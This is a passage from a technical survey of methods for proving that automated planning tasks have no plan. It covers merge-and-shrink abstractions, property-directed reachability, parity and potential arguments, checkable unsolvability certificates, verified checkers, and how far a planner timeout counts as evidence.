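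Planners had used this method to estimate distances, which limits the states they can usefully group. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that planners can group many more states if they only need to know whether a plan exists. In the original parcel task, for example, the robot can always walk between the three rooms, so the method can treat them as a single place. This shortens the plan from four steps to two but can't affect whether one exists. With the safety rule, entering B also depends on the gripper, so the method keeps the rooms separate. If it grouped them anyway, the robot in the simplified task could pick up the parcel "somewhere" and drop it in C, and the method could no longer prove that no plan exists.

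Hoffmann and colleagues prove that if every grouping step meets their safety condition, the final result has a plan exactly when the original task does. The result may be too large to compute, so they also tested versions that group more aggressively. These can miss an unsolvable task but never declare a solvable one unsolvable. The table shows how many of 183 unsolvable tasks the main methods settled within 30 minutes each.

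| Method | Tasks proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| $h^2$ on the initial state, without search | 23 |
| Projections (Bäckström and colleagues) | 39 |
| Search without a heuristic | 66 |
| Search with $h^{\max}$ | 78 |
| Search on compactly stored sets of states, with $h^2$ | 98 |
| Best earlier merge-and-shrink | 98 |
| New merge-and-shrink | 111 |
| New merge-and-shrink, with $h^2$ preprocessing | 119 |

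The projection method did worse here than plain search. For example, it failed on all 24 peg solitaire tasks, while plain search solved them all. Bäckström and colleagues had warned that their set of six tasks was small and probably biased. The new groupings account for only part of merge-and-shrink's lead. Changing the order in which the best earlier version adds variables raised that version's score from 98 to 108. The grouping method that is most powerful in theory settled only 49 tasks because it took too long to compute.

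The groups need not come from individual variables. *Core Challenge 2023* (2023) describes a planner for puzzles in which tokens move across a graph and no two may ever be on neighbouring nodes. The planner colours the nodes and records only how many tokens are on each colour. It discards combinations of counts that no legal arrangement can have and explores all the rest. If it can't reach the goal's counts, the puzzle is unsolvable.

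### Working backwards from the goal

SAT-based planners normally cannot stop on an unsolvable task unless a maximum plan length is known. Property-directed reachability, which Aaron Bradley developed for checking hardware designs, removes this limitation. *Property Directed Reachability for Automated Planning* (Suda, 2014) adapted it to planning.

The method maintains a series of layers $L_0, L_1, L_2, \dots$, where $L_i$ contains every state from which the goal is at most $i$ steps away. $L_0$ contains exactly the goal states. The other layers start out containing all states, and the planner gradually removes states from $L_i$ that can't reach the goal within $i$ steps. To do this, it picks a state in $L_i$ and checks whether a single action leads to a state in $L_{i-1}$. If so, it continues from that new state. If not, it looks for a small combination of facts that explains the failure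 and removes every state with that combination from $L_i$ and the layers below it, which can rule out a huge number of states at once.

If two neighbouring layers are equal and don't contain the initial state, no plan exists. Let $L$ be the set of states in both layers. It contains all the goal states. It also contains every state from which one action leads into $L$, because such states belong to the next layer, which is the same set. Following any plan backwards from the goal therefore never leaves $L$, so no plan can start at the initial state.

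For the parcel task with the safety rule, the exact layers contain 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 8 of the 12 states. The last two layers are equal, which proves that no plan exists. The four states outside them are the ones the exhaustive search visited. A planner doesn't have to list these states, because two combinations of facts exclude all four: "parcel in A", and "robot in A" together with "robot holds parcel".

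Suda proves that the method always terminates with the right answer if it has enough time and memory, but in practice it can run out of either. More than 99% of the benchmark tasks in Suda's experiments were solvable, so the results give little evidence of how often this happens on unsolvable tasks. In *Property Directed Reachability for Planning Revisited*, Clifton and Gretton (2023) tested several versions, some running on 48 processor cores, on unsolvable tasks from a 2016 planning competition. In four domains, none of the versions proved any task unsolvable within 30 minutes. Eriksson and Helmert (2020) show in *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability* that when the method does prove a task unsolvable, it can also produce a proof for another program to check.

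### Assigning weights to facts

Some proofs don't require exploring any states. Suppose the planner can give each fact a weight so that no action lowers the total weight of the true facts. If the initial state has a higher total than every goal state, no plan exists. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Downward Aidos*, call these totals dead-end potentials and find suitable weights by linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. The weights can also apply to pairs of facts.

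One of their test domains is a puzzle on an $n \times n$ board. Pebbles occupy the corner square (0,0) and its neighbours (0,1) and (1,0), and the goal is to clear these three squares. A move removes a pebble from $(x,y)$ and puts new ones on $(x+1,y)$ and $(x,y+1)$, which must both be empty. Give a pebble on $(x,y)$ the weight $1/2^{x+y}$. Each new pebble has half the weight of the old one, so the total never changes. At the start it is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 2$. Even if the board were infinite and every square had a pebble, the total would be

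$$\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots\right)^2 = 4,$$

of which 2 belongs to the three corner squares. On a finite board, the other squares therefore have a total weight of less than 2, and the pebbles can't all fit there. Search without a heuristic solved six of the 23 tasks in this domain, and dead-end potentials solved all of them.

Seipp and colleagues combined this method with others in Aidos, which won the 2016 competition. In a later test on the 455 competition tasks, some of which were solvable, Aidos solved 263, compared with 174 for search without a heuristic. Dead-end potentials alone solved 234. With $h^2$ preprocessing, they detected every unsolvable task from the initial state in the gripper domain, one of the four domains where Clifton and Gretton's planners proved nothing. But Aidos solved only ten of 25 sliding-tile puzzles, no more than search without a heuristic.

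### The 15-puzzle

The 15-puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one gap in a 4 × 4 frame. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. In 1880, the dentist Charles Pevey offered a set of teeth worth $25 to anyone who could solve it from a position in which only tiles 14 and 15 are swapped. Nobody claimed the prize, because the task is unsolvable.

About $1.05 \times 10^{13}$ states are reachable from that position. A search that processed a million per second would take four months. Projections don't help unless they are almost as large as the full puzzle. A projection that leaves out any two tiles has a plan, because the real puzzle has a sequence of moves that puts all the other tiles in place and leaves those two swapped. For the same reason, $h^2$ can't rule out the goal, and neither can any version that tracks combinations of up to 13 facts.

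But *Detecting Unsolvability Based on Separating Functions* (Christen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2022) starts from a short proof. We read the tiles along a snaking path, with the first row from left to right, the second from right to left, and so on. Ignoring the gap, we count the pairs whose order differs from the goal. Sliding a tile along the path doesn't change the order of the tiles. Any other move takes a tile past 2, 4 or 6 others on the path, and passing each one reverses one pair. The number of wrongly ordered pairs therefore changes by an even amount. It is 1 at the start and would have to be 0 at the goal, so no sequence of moves can reach the goal.

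This function is odd at the start, even at the goal and unaffected by any move. Christen and colleagues call such a function a separating function. In general, a separating function assigns a value to each state so that the value of every state reachable from the start has some relation to the start's value, and the goal's value does not. Dead-end potentials are also separating functions, and their relation is "at least as large as".

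To find a parity argument automatically, the planner considers functions of the form

$$\varphi(s) = \sum_{f \text{ true in } s} w(f) \pmod 2,$$

where each $f$ is a fact or a pair of facts and each weight $w(f)$ is 0 or 1. Finding the weights amounts to solving a system of linear equations, as a small version of the puzzle Lights Out shows. Five lamps stand in a row, and pressing a lamp switches it and its immediate neighbours on or off. Only lamp 1 is lit, and the goal is to turn everything off. Let $w_i$ be the weight of "lamp $i$ is lit". Each press must leave the parity unchanged, which gives five equations modulo 2:

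$$\begin{aligned}
w_1+w_2&=0, & w_1+w_2+w_3&=0, & w_2+w_3+w_4&=0,\\
w_3+w_4+w_5&=0, & w_4+w_5&=0.
\end{aligned}$$

The start and the goal must have different parities, so $w_1 = 1$, and the solution is $w = (1,1,0,1,1)$. This means that every press changes an even number of the lamps 1, 2, 4 and 5. Only one of these is lit at the start, so the number lit stays odd and they can't all be turned off.

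Sliding tiles are more complicated because the argument concerns pairs of tiles, and the effect of a move on a pair depends on where the other tile is. Writing a separate equation for every state would take far too long. Christen and colleagues avoid this by adding an unknown for each action and each variable that the action leaves unchanged. This unknown stands for the variable's contribution to the change in parity, which must be the same whatever the variable's value. The number of equations then grows only polynomially with the size of the task, and the planner can solve them by Gaussian elimination, the usual method of adding equations to eliminate unknowns.

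Fast Downward's representation of the puzzle also includes impossible states in which a tile is in several places at once, and the parity argument fails for these. Christen and colleagues use $h^2$ to remove equations that concern only such states. Without this step, their method found no separating function for any of the sliding-tile tasks. The table shows how many unsolvable tasks each method settled within 30 minutes.

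| Domain | Unsolvable tasks | Parity, single facts | Parity, pairs | Dead-end potentials, pairs | Aidos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out | 74 | 74 | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| Peg solitaire | 24 | 22 | 22 | 4 | 24 |
| Sliding tiles | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Christen and colleagues also tested the method on 50 unsolvable 24-puzzles, with a longer time limit. A 24-puzzle is played on a 5 × 5 board and has about $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ reachable states. The method proved all 50 unsolvable, in an average of 98 minutes each.

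Parity arguments are useful in few other domains. In the remaining 12 test domains, the version with pairs found none for tasks that $h^2$ couldn't already settle, and the version with single facts found only one. Every unsolvable task has a separating function, such as the one that assigns 0 to all reachable states and 1 to all others. But writing such a function as a weighted sum may require exponentially many combinations of facts, and finding one is in general as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. If the equations have no solution, this therefore shows only that no parity argument of this form works. Since the running time is fairly predictable, Christen and colleagues suggest trying this method first and falling back on a complete search if it fails.

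## How can someone else check a claim that no plan exists?

A program can check a plan, however it was found, by applying its actions one by one from the initial state and testing that each is applicable and that the last state is a goal state. The answer "unsolvable" can't be checked this way because it contains no actions to apply. When a planning competition for unsolvable tasks was first held in 2016, there was no general tool for checking such answers. The organisers could only discourage guessing, by disqualifying a planner from a whole domain if it called a solvable task unsolvable. That works only if someone already knows whether the task is solvable, so it doesn't help a user with a new task. In *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) therefore had planners output an argument for the answer that a separate program can check.

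### A set that no action leads out of

The argument is a set $S$ of states, which they call an inductive certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. $S$ contains the initial state.
2. $S$ contains no goal state.
3. $S$ is inductive, so no action leads from a state in $S$ to a state outside it.

Such a set proves that no plan exists. A plan would have to start in $S$ by the first condition, and each of its actions would lead to another state in $S$ by the third. Its last state would then be in $S$ too, so by the second condition it would not be a goal state.

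Every unsolvable task has an inductive certificate, namely the set of all states reachable from the initial state. This set contains the initial state, and no action leads out of it. It contains no goal state, because the actions leading to one would be a plan.

For the parcel task with the safety rule, let $S$ contain the states in which the parcel lies in A, or the robot is in A and holding the parcel. The parcel starts in A, so the initial state is in $S$. No state in $S$ is a goal state, because the parcel doesn't lie in C in any of them. No action leads out of $S$ either. While the parcel lies in A, the robot can move between rooms, which leaves the parcel in A, or pick it up, which leaves the robot in A holding the parcel. The robot can then only drop it in A again, because B is the only neighbouring room and the robot may not enter it with a full gripper. All three conditions therefore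 hold, and checking them requires no search.

### Checking a set without listing its states

A certificate for a realistic task may contain too many states to list, so a planner describes the set with a logical formula $\varphi$ about the facts. The formula has to be more precise than an English description. The parcel task has eight facts, which gives $2^8 = 256$ combinations, most of them impossible. In one, the parcel lies in both A and C. This combination satisfies both "the parcel lies in A" and the goal, so a checker that works with facts would reject the certificate above.

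Write $r_A, r_B, r_C$ for the robot's room, $p_A, p_B, p_C$ for where the parcel lies, $h$ for "robot holds parcel" and $e$ for "gripper empty". The following formula does work:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\neg p_B \wedge \neg p_C \wedge \neg(h \wedge e) \wedge \neg(h \wedge r_B) \wedge \neg(h \wedge r_C)\\
&\wedge \neg(r_A \wedge r_B) \wedge \neg(r_A \wedge r_C) \wedge \neg(r_B \wedge r_C).
\end{aligned}$$

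It allows 20 of the 256 combinations. Four are the reachable states, and the other 16 are unreachable, which a certificate may include.

To check the third condition, the checker takes each action $a$ in turn and uses two copies of every fact, a plain one for the state before the action and a primed one for the state after it. A formula $\tau_a$ links them. It requires the preconditions to hold before the action, the added facts to be true and the deleted facts false afterwards, and everything else to stay the same. The checker then tests whether

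$$\varphi \wedge \tau_a \models \varphi',$$

that is, whether $\varphi$ must still hold after the action if it held before. For the move from A to B, consider the part $\neg(h \wedge r_B)$. The robot is in B afterwards, so $h$ has to be false. The safety rule makes $e$ a precondition of the move, and $\varphi$ doesn't allow $h$ and $e$ together, so $h$ was false before the move and still is. Without the safety rule, this test fails, because the robot may be holding the parcel in A and can walk into B with it. The same formula is therefore not a certificate for the original, solvable task. With ten actions and eight parts, the whole condition takes 80 small tests.

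Testing whether one arbitrary formula implies another can take exponential time, so Eriksson and colleagues restrict the formats. They allow 2-CNF formulas, like the one above, in which every part mentions at most two facts. They also allow Horn formulas, whose parts may be longer but contain at most one fact that isn't negated. Finally, they allow binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a kind of flowchart that tests the facts in a fixed order and ends in "yes" or "no". In all three formats, a checker can verify an inductive certificate in time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the task. The certificate may still be exponentially long for some tasks (unless NP = PSPACE).

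### How a planner produces the set

A search without a heuristic has the certificate in memory when it stops, because it has visited every reachable state. The planner only has to convert those states into a BDD. A search backwards from the goal finds every state that can reach the goal, and the certificate is the set of all other states.

A heuristic search does not explore beyond the states it discards as dead ends, so the planner has to justify discarding each one. For heuristics based on the delete relaxation, the justification is a list of facts that can never become true from the discarded state, including at least one goal fact. The states in which all the listed facts are false form an inductive set without a goal state. For $h^2$, the list also contains pairs of facts that can never be true together.

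Eriksson, Röger and Helmert illustrate this in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* with Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes but can't pull them. Suppose a box starts between two walls, can never leave a wall once pushed against it, and has its goal square at neither wall. The heuristic supplies one set of states for "box at the upper wall" and another for "box at the lower wall". The search only has to list the states in which the box is still on its first square and the player walks around it. The certificate is a collection containing one set for each listed state and one for each wall. The checker confirms that, for each set, every action leads from that set into a single set of the collection.

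All the sets in such a collection must have the same format, so a planner could certify a search that used either merge-and-shrink or $h^2$, but not one that used both heuristics. Merge-and-shrink produces BDDs, but the pairs from $h^2$ can require an enormous BDD and so need one of the other formats. Invalid certificates were also hard to debug, because people could rarely understand why a test on a huge set had failed.

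### A proof system

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, replaced the single set with a proof in small steps. They call a state *dead* if no plan passes through it. Every dead end is dead, but so is every state that can't be reached from the initial state. A set is dead if all its states are. A proof starts with statements about particular sets, which the checker tests in much the same way as before, and derives others from them by fixed rules. The example below uses these rules:

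- **Subset:** a set is dead if it is part of a dead set.
- **Goal:** $S$ is dead if every action leads from $S$ either back into $S$ or into a dead set, and all the goal states in $S$ are dead.
- **Start:** everything outside $S$ is dead if every action leads from $S$ either back into $S$ or into a dead set, and $S$ contains the initial state.
- **Conclusion:** the task is unsolvable if its initial state is dead.

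The goal and start rules are valid for almost the same reason. Suppose a plan passes through a state in $S$. The next state is in $S$ or in a dead set, but no plan can pass through a dead set, so it is in $S$. The same is true of every later state. Under the goal rule, the plan would have to end in a goal state in $S$, but those are all dead, so no plan passes through $S$. Under the start rule, every plan begins in $S$, so no plan leaves $S$.

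These rules let us use the English description of the parcel certificate after all. Let $T$ contain every combination of facts in which the parcel lies in A, or the robot is in A and holding the parcel. Let $M$ contain the combinations that make sense, meaning those in which the robot is in at most one room, the parcel is in at most one place (counting the gripper), and the gripper is not both empty and full.

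| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $M$ contains the initial state | Tested |
| 2 | Every action leads from $M$ back into $M$ | Tested |
| 3 | Everything outside $M$ is dead | Start rule, 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Every goal state in $T$ is outside $M$ | Tested |
| 5 | Every goal state in $T$ is dead | Subset rule, 3 and 4 |
| 6 | Every action leads from $T$ back into $T$ or outside $M$ | Tested |
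| 7 | $T$ is dead | Goal rule, 3, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | $T$ contains the initial state | Tested |
| 9 | The initial state is dead | Subset rule, 7 and 8 |
| 10 | The task is unsolvable | Conclusion, 9 |

(Formally, step 3 also uses a rule that the empty set is dead.) Step 6 shows why it helps to rule out the senseless combinations first. In one of them, the robot is in A and C at once and holds the parcel. If the robot drops the parcel in C, the new combination is no longer in $T$, but the robot is still in two rooms, so step 3 has already ruled that combination out.

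The checker tests five of these statements by computation. For the rest, it only compares the wording of each step with the rule's wording. If a proof is wrong, the first step that fails shows where the error is.

A proof can use different formats for different parts, which solves the problem with multiple heuristics. The planner proves each discarded state dead in whatever format suits the heuristic that discarded it, then combines these states into one dead set $D$. Every action from a state that the search expanded leads to another expanded state or into $D$, so the planner applies the goal rule to the expanded states.

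### What certificates cost

Certificates are of little use if planners can produce them only for easy tasks, so in 2018 Eriksson and colleagues tested planners on 697 unsolvable tasks. Planners had 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory, whether or not they produced a certificate, and the checker had four hours. The last planner in the table, by Steinmetz and Hoffmann, tracks combinations of facts as $h^2$ does, and adds new combinations as it learns to recognise more dead ends.

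| Planner | Tasks proved unsolvable without certificates | Single-format certificates: produced / verified | Proofs by rules: produced / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* with $h^{\max}$ | 211 | 135 / 125 | 168 / 167 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink | 230 | 200 / 163 | 191 / 184 |
| A* with $h^2$ | 183 | not tested | 177 / 177 |
| A* with merge-and-shrink and $h^2$ | 204 | not tested | 199 / 195 |
| Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner | 385 | not tested | 386 / 383 |

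With the older certificates, a user who accepted only verified answers would have lost 41% of the results for $h^{\max}$ and 29% of those for merge-and-shrink. With the proof system, these losses fall to 21% and 20%, and the other planners each lose less than 5%. Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner proved by far the most tasks unsolvable and lost the smallest share of its results to certification, almost none. In this experiment, it ran until it could show that the initial state was a dead end, so its proof needs only one inductive set, whereas a search with $h^{\max}$ may need a different set for every state it discards.

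Proofs by rules usually took more memory to produce, but on the harder $h^{\max}$ tasks the planner that wrote them was about ten times as fast as the one that wrote the older certificates. For merge-and-shrink, the proofs were often much smaller than the older certificates. In one extreme case, the proof took up 60 KiB and the older certificate 19.2 GiB. In the 2017 experiments, checking time grew only slightly faster than certificate size. On these figures, the extra computation is a reason not to certify every run of an $h^{\max}$ search, but an important "unsolvable" result is still worth certifying. A user can also run the ordinary planner first and repeat only the runs that matter with certification.

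The checker at first rejected proofs from Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner in two domains because the program didn't implement quite the method described in their paper. The program also used information about which pairs of facts can't be true together, and the proofs didn't justify this. After Eriksson and colleagues added the missing pairs, the proofs were valid. The planner's answers were right, but the published argument didn't fully explain them.

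### Property-directed reachability

When property-directed reachability succeeds on an unsolvable task, its final layer $L$ contains every goal state but not the initial state, and no action leads into $L$ from outside. A backward version of the proof system's rules can then establish that every state in $L$ is dead. This includes all goal states, so the task is unsolvable.

Many versions of the method call a SAT solver, and each time the solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, that claim also needs a proof. SAT solvers can already produce such proofs, and Eriksson and Helmert added rules that let a planning proof include them (described in Nicodemus, 2026, *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*). They also showed that a version of the method without a SAT solver can produce proofs in the original system. For that version, they extended the checker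 to accept dual-Horn formulas, whose parts each contain at most one negated fact.

### Proving that no plan is cheaper

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify a more general claim, that no plan costs less than some bound $B$. If the planner has found a plan that costs $B$, the certificate proves that this plan is optimal. If $B$ is higher than the cost of every path that repeats no state, the certificate proves that the task is unsolvable.

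The certificate is again a set that no action leads out of, but its members are pairs $(s, c)$ of a state and the total cost of the actions taken to reach it. It must contain the initial state at cost 0 and no goal state at a cost below $B$. If it contains $(s,c)$ and an action of cost $k$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, it must also contain $(s', c+k)$, unless $c+k$ is at least $B$.

In the original parcel task, suppose every action costs 1. To prove that the four-step plan is a cheapest one, we can use the set of all pairs in which the cost so far is at least the number in this table:

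| Where the parcel is | Minimum cost |
|---|---|
| Lying in A | 0 |
| In the gripper, robot in A | 1 |
| In the gripper, robot in B | 2 |
| In the gripper, robot in C | 3 |
| Lying in B | 3 |
| Lying in C | 4 |

The number is 0 at the start, and each action costs 1 and raises it by at most 1. So no action leads out of the set, and the parcel can't reach C at a cost below 4.

Dold and colleagues write these sets and proofs with pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities with whole-number coefficients over true-or-false variables, such as $x + y + z \ge 2$. A proof can add two inequalities, or divide one by a whole number and round up. For example, dividing $2x + 2y \ge 1$ by 2 and rounding up gives $x + y \ge 1$. These rules make counting arguments easy. For the van with ten seats and eleven people, a planner no longer has to track combinations of eleven facts. If the task has a fact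 for each free seat, one inequality is enough: the number of people in the van plus the number of free seats is at most ten. No action raises this sum, and the goal requires it to be at least eleven.

A general-purpose program called VeriPB can check the proof because most of it is ordinary arithmetic. Dold (2024), in *Verified Planning*, stresses that whoever checks it needn't know anything about planning, and that the proof certifies one particular result rather than the planner.

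According to Dold and colleagues' analysis, logging a proof slows A* by at most a constant factor, provided that logging the heuristic's part of the proof also adds at most a constant factor. They did not measure this factor, and in January 2026 Nicodemus knew of no implementation. The 2018 proof system therefore has much better experimental support so far, though the newer certificates also cover cost bounds.

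### Who checks the checker?

A checker is much simpler than a planner, but it can also contain bugs. Nicodemus found a serious one in Helve, the C++ checker for the proof system. When Helve checked a statement of the form "every action in set $X$ is also in set $Y$", a mistyped variable name made it compare $Y$ with itself, so it accepted every such statement.

In principle, this is enough to "prove" almost any task unsolvable. The empty set of actions trivially leads nowhere from the initial state. If the checker also accepts that every action belongs to the empty set, then no action leads anywhere, so the task is unsolvable unless the initial state is already a goal state. Helve doesn't accept this exact proof, because it rejects certain statements that contain no set defined by the planner, but Nicodemus notes that one can adapt the proof to particular tasks.

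Nicodemus found the bug while writing a new checker in Lean 4, a programming language that can also be used to prove theorems about programs. The main theorem is that the checker accepts a certificate of unsolvability only if the task has no plan. Nicodemus also found an error in an earlier definition of dead states. Only the states *after* each action counted as part of a plan, so the initial state could be dead even though a plan existed, which would make the conclusion rule false.

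In January 2026, the Lean checker could not yet check an actual certificate because the formats for sets of states were missing. Work seems to have continued, since the project's page, *validator*, on the Lean package index Reservoir lists seven versions and a dependency on a BDD library.

The pseudo-Boolean certificates are getting verified checkers too. CakePB, a version of the VeriPB checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness, already existed. Nicodemus thought supporting these certificates in Lean would probably require a new checker written in Lean. A month later, *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) presented one that handles proofs with tens of thousands of steps and turns each proof into a Lean theorem that other Lean proofs can use.

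*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, June 2026) is a machine-checked version of Dold and colleagues' theory, including the proof that a valid certificate rules out any plan with a cost below the certified bound. Language models wrote it from Dold and colleagues' paper. Traytel steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the first part, and Claude Fable 5 did the rest without much interaction. The proof assistant Isabelle checks every step, so the proofs are as reliable as if a person had written them. But Isabelle would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, so someone still has to read the definitions and the theorem statement.

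### A verified route for tasks with timing

*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* covers tasks in which actions have durations and may overlap. A program translates the task into a network of timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks, and an existing tool called TChecker explores the network. TChecker, not the planner, produces a certificate that the network can't reach its goal, and a verified program checks the certificate.

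This result applies to the planning task only if the translation is correct. David Wang and Mohammad Abdulaziz therefore proved in Isabelle that if the task has a plan, the network can reach its goal, so if the network can't reach its goal, no plan exists. They don't need the converse, so the translation can be too permissive. For example, if a numeric condition must hold throughout an action, the network tests it only at the action's start and end. The system may then fail to prove that a task is unsolvable, but it can't declare a solvable one unsolvable.

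With limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory, the verified system proved 75 of 397 unsolvable tasks unsolvable. It ran out of time on 176 tasks and out of memory on 135, and reached no verdict on the other 11. Five unverified alternatives proved between 2 and 146, and two of them proved fewer than the verified system. In one domain with 128 tasks, where robots carry pallets on limited battery power, the verified system proved none and the best alternative proved 22. That alternative looks for an inductive set defined by comparisons between numeric variables instead of exploring the state space. So the guarantee reduces coverage somewhat here, but much of the difference comes from how the underlying tools search.

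The proof took the most work, at about 43,000 lines, compared with 17,500 for Abdulaziz and Kurz's verified encoder for SAT-based planning. AI has also changed how much of this work people do. People wrote most of the original part, but Claude models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the system to numeric variables.

Nicodemus points out that this approach can't certify the answers of existing planners, because they don't produce certificates for timed automata. If Fast Downward reports that a task is unsolvable, a user who wants to check that run still needs a planner that produces proofs.

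### What one still has to trust

Nobody has to trust the planner or TChecker, because a separate program checks their output. For the temporal system, Wang and Abdulaziz write that one must still trust the core of Isabelle, the tool that turns verified definitions into executable code, the compiler and the hardware. Many other projects use the same components, so errors in them have a good chance of being found.

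The step before the proof is the weaker point. People usually write planning tasks in PDDL, a language with general action descriptions such as "move from room $x$ to room $y$". A parser reads this description, and a *grounder* replaces it with one action for each suitable pair of rooms. The certificate applies to the resulting list of facts and actions. In the temporal system, neither the parser nor the grounder is verified.

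The checkers for classical planning depend on Fast Downward for the same step. If its grounder wrongly omitted the action "drop the parcel in C", the original parcel task would become unsolvable, and the planner could write a valid certificate for it. The checker would accept the certificate because it receives the same faulty list of actions.

Plans are safer in this respect because validators such as VAL read the original PDDL description, so they can catch a plan that relies on a translation error. A checker for negative answers would need its own grounder, preferably a verified one, to give the same protection. A verified plan validator in Isabelle already includes one, but Nicodemus expects it would be hard to connect to a checker written in Lean. Wang and Abdulaziz plan to verify the grounder in their own system.

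## How much evidence is a timeout that no plan exists?

A planner can prove a task unsolvable only if it finishes, and many runs reach their time limit first. Such a timeout proves nothing, but it isn't worthless. If a planner usually solves tasks of some kind within seconds and has now spent an hour on one of them, it is reasonable to suspect that this task has no plan. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong that suspicion should be. (The same reasoning applies if the planner runs out of memory.)

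### Bayes' rule for timeouts

The calculation needs three numbers:

- the prior $p$, the probability before the run that the task is unsolvable
- the miss rate $m$, the share of solvable tasks on which the planner times out
- the proof rate $r$, the share of unsolvable tasks that it proves unsolvable

If the planner's unsolvability claims are sound and every run ends with a plan, a proof or a timeout, then

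$$P(\text{unsolvable} \mid \text{timeout}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)m}.$$

If a planner with a miss rate of 35% runs on 1,000 tasks, of which 10% are unsolvable, it times out on 315 of the 900 solvable tasks. If it never proves unsolvability, it also times out on all 100 unsolvable tasks, so 100 of its 415 timeouts (24%) are on unsolvable tasks. If it proves unsolvability for half of those 100 tasks, it times out on only the other 50, and the share falls to 50 of 365 timeouts (14%).

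A timeout is weaker evidence that no plan exists when it comes from the planner that can prove unsolvability. That planner proves half of the unsolvable tasks unsolvable, so fewer of its timeouts are on unsolvable tasks, but it times out on just as many solvable tasks as the other planner. It is still the more useful planner, since it gives a definite answer on the 50 tasks it proves unsolvable.

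A timeout multiplies the odds that the task is unsolvable by $(1-r)/m$. This factor is 2.9 for the planner that proves nothing and 1.4 for the one that proves half. If $r = 1-m$, the factor is 1 and a timeout is no evidence either way. That could easily happen. The best method in Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison had a proof rate of 65%, and with a miss rate of 35%, a timeout from such a planner would leave the probability that the task is unsolvable at 10%. With a proof rate of 90% and the same miss rate, a timeout would be evidence that a plan exists, and the probability would fall to 3%.

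A timeout is strong evidence that no plan exists only if the planner rarely times out on solvable tasks. For a timeout to raise the probability that no plan exists from 10% to 95%, even a planner that never proves unsolvability would have to time out on fewer than 0.6% of solvable tasks.

### Estimating the miss rate

The 35% figure comes from *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; revised 2026). The comparison used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, and gave conventional planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, a planner that combines several search methods, solved 234 tasks and failed on 126. If all 360 tasks have plans, it missed 35%.

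Corrêa and colleagues don't state that all the tasks have plans. The best results in each domain add up to 289 solved tasks, so at least that many have plans, and the miss rate is between 19% (55 out of 289) and 35%. At a 19% miss rate, a timeout of a planner that never proves unsolvability would raise the probability that no plan exists from 10% to 37%, compared with 24% at a 35% miss rate.

The true figure is probably close to 35%. The new tasks follow the same parameter ranges as those of a 2023 planning competition. Its organisers, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), report in their slides, *IPC 2023*, that they generated a plan for every competition task with a domain-specific strategy and then validated the plan. No quick strategy exists for Sokoban, so they first moved the boxes around an empty grid and then put walls only on squares that these moves had left untouched. This is indirect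 evidence that the new tasks are solvable. Blocksworld tasks don't need such evidence because that domain has no dead ends.

In the Spanner domain, the planner LAMA failed to solve 30 of 45 tasks, though all 45 had plans. In each task, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners that each break after one use, and tightens nuts at the far end. We know the plans exist because GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, solved all 45 tasks from a single prompt and without tools, and a validator confirmed its plans.

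These tasks are easy for a person, who would pick up enough spanners on the way. LAMA probably has trouble with them because it uses FF's heuristic, which ignores deletions. In the relaxed task a spanner never breaks, so one seems to be enough for all the nuts, and the heuristic doesn't favor collecting the others before it is too late to go back.

### Miss rates differ between domains

LAMA's results show how much the evidence from a timeout depends on the domain. The last column assumes that all the tasks have plans, that the prior is 10% and that LAMA proves no task unsolvable.

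| Domain | Solved, out of 45 | Miss rate | Probability of "unsolvable" after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 0% | Close to 100%, if the rate is exact |
| Transport | 33 | 27% | 29% |
| Blocksworld | 28 | 38% | 23% |
| Sokoban | 21 | 53% | 17% |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 60% | 16% |
| Spanner | 15 | 67% | 14% |

The Miconic figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only 45 tasks. A planner that misses 6% of such tasks would still solve all 45 about one time in 16, and with that miss rate the probability that no plan exists, given a timeout, would be only 65%. In *Comparing Planners*, Wissow (2024) asks for comparisons that include a measure of certainty, which tables of solved tasks lack.

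Even within a domain, the average miss rate can mislead because tasks differ in size. The Blocksworld tasks had between 5 and 477 blocks. If LAMA times out on a task with ten blocks, the relevant miss rate is the one for small tasks, which is surely far below 38%.

Scorpion Maidu's record varies just as much. It was one of the two winners of the 2023 competition's track for finding good plans, described in *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024). It scored 19.6 points in a domain about laying out quantum circuits and none in Labyrinth, where the maze changes as the agent moves through it. A low-ranked planner from the Hapori family scored none for quantum circuits and 14.1 in Labyrinth. Since each solved task was worth at most one point, at least 15 Labyrinth tasks had plans that Scorpion Maidu did not find.

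### Several planners can miss the same plan

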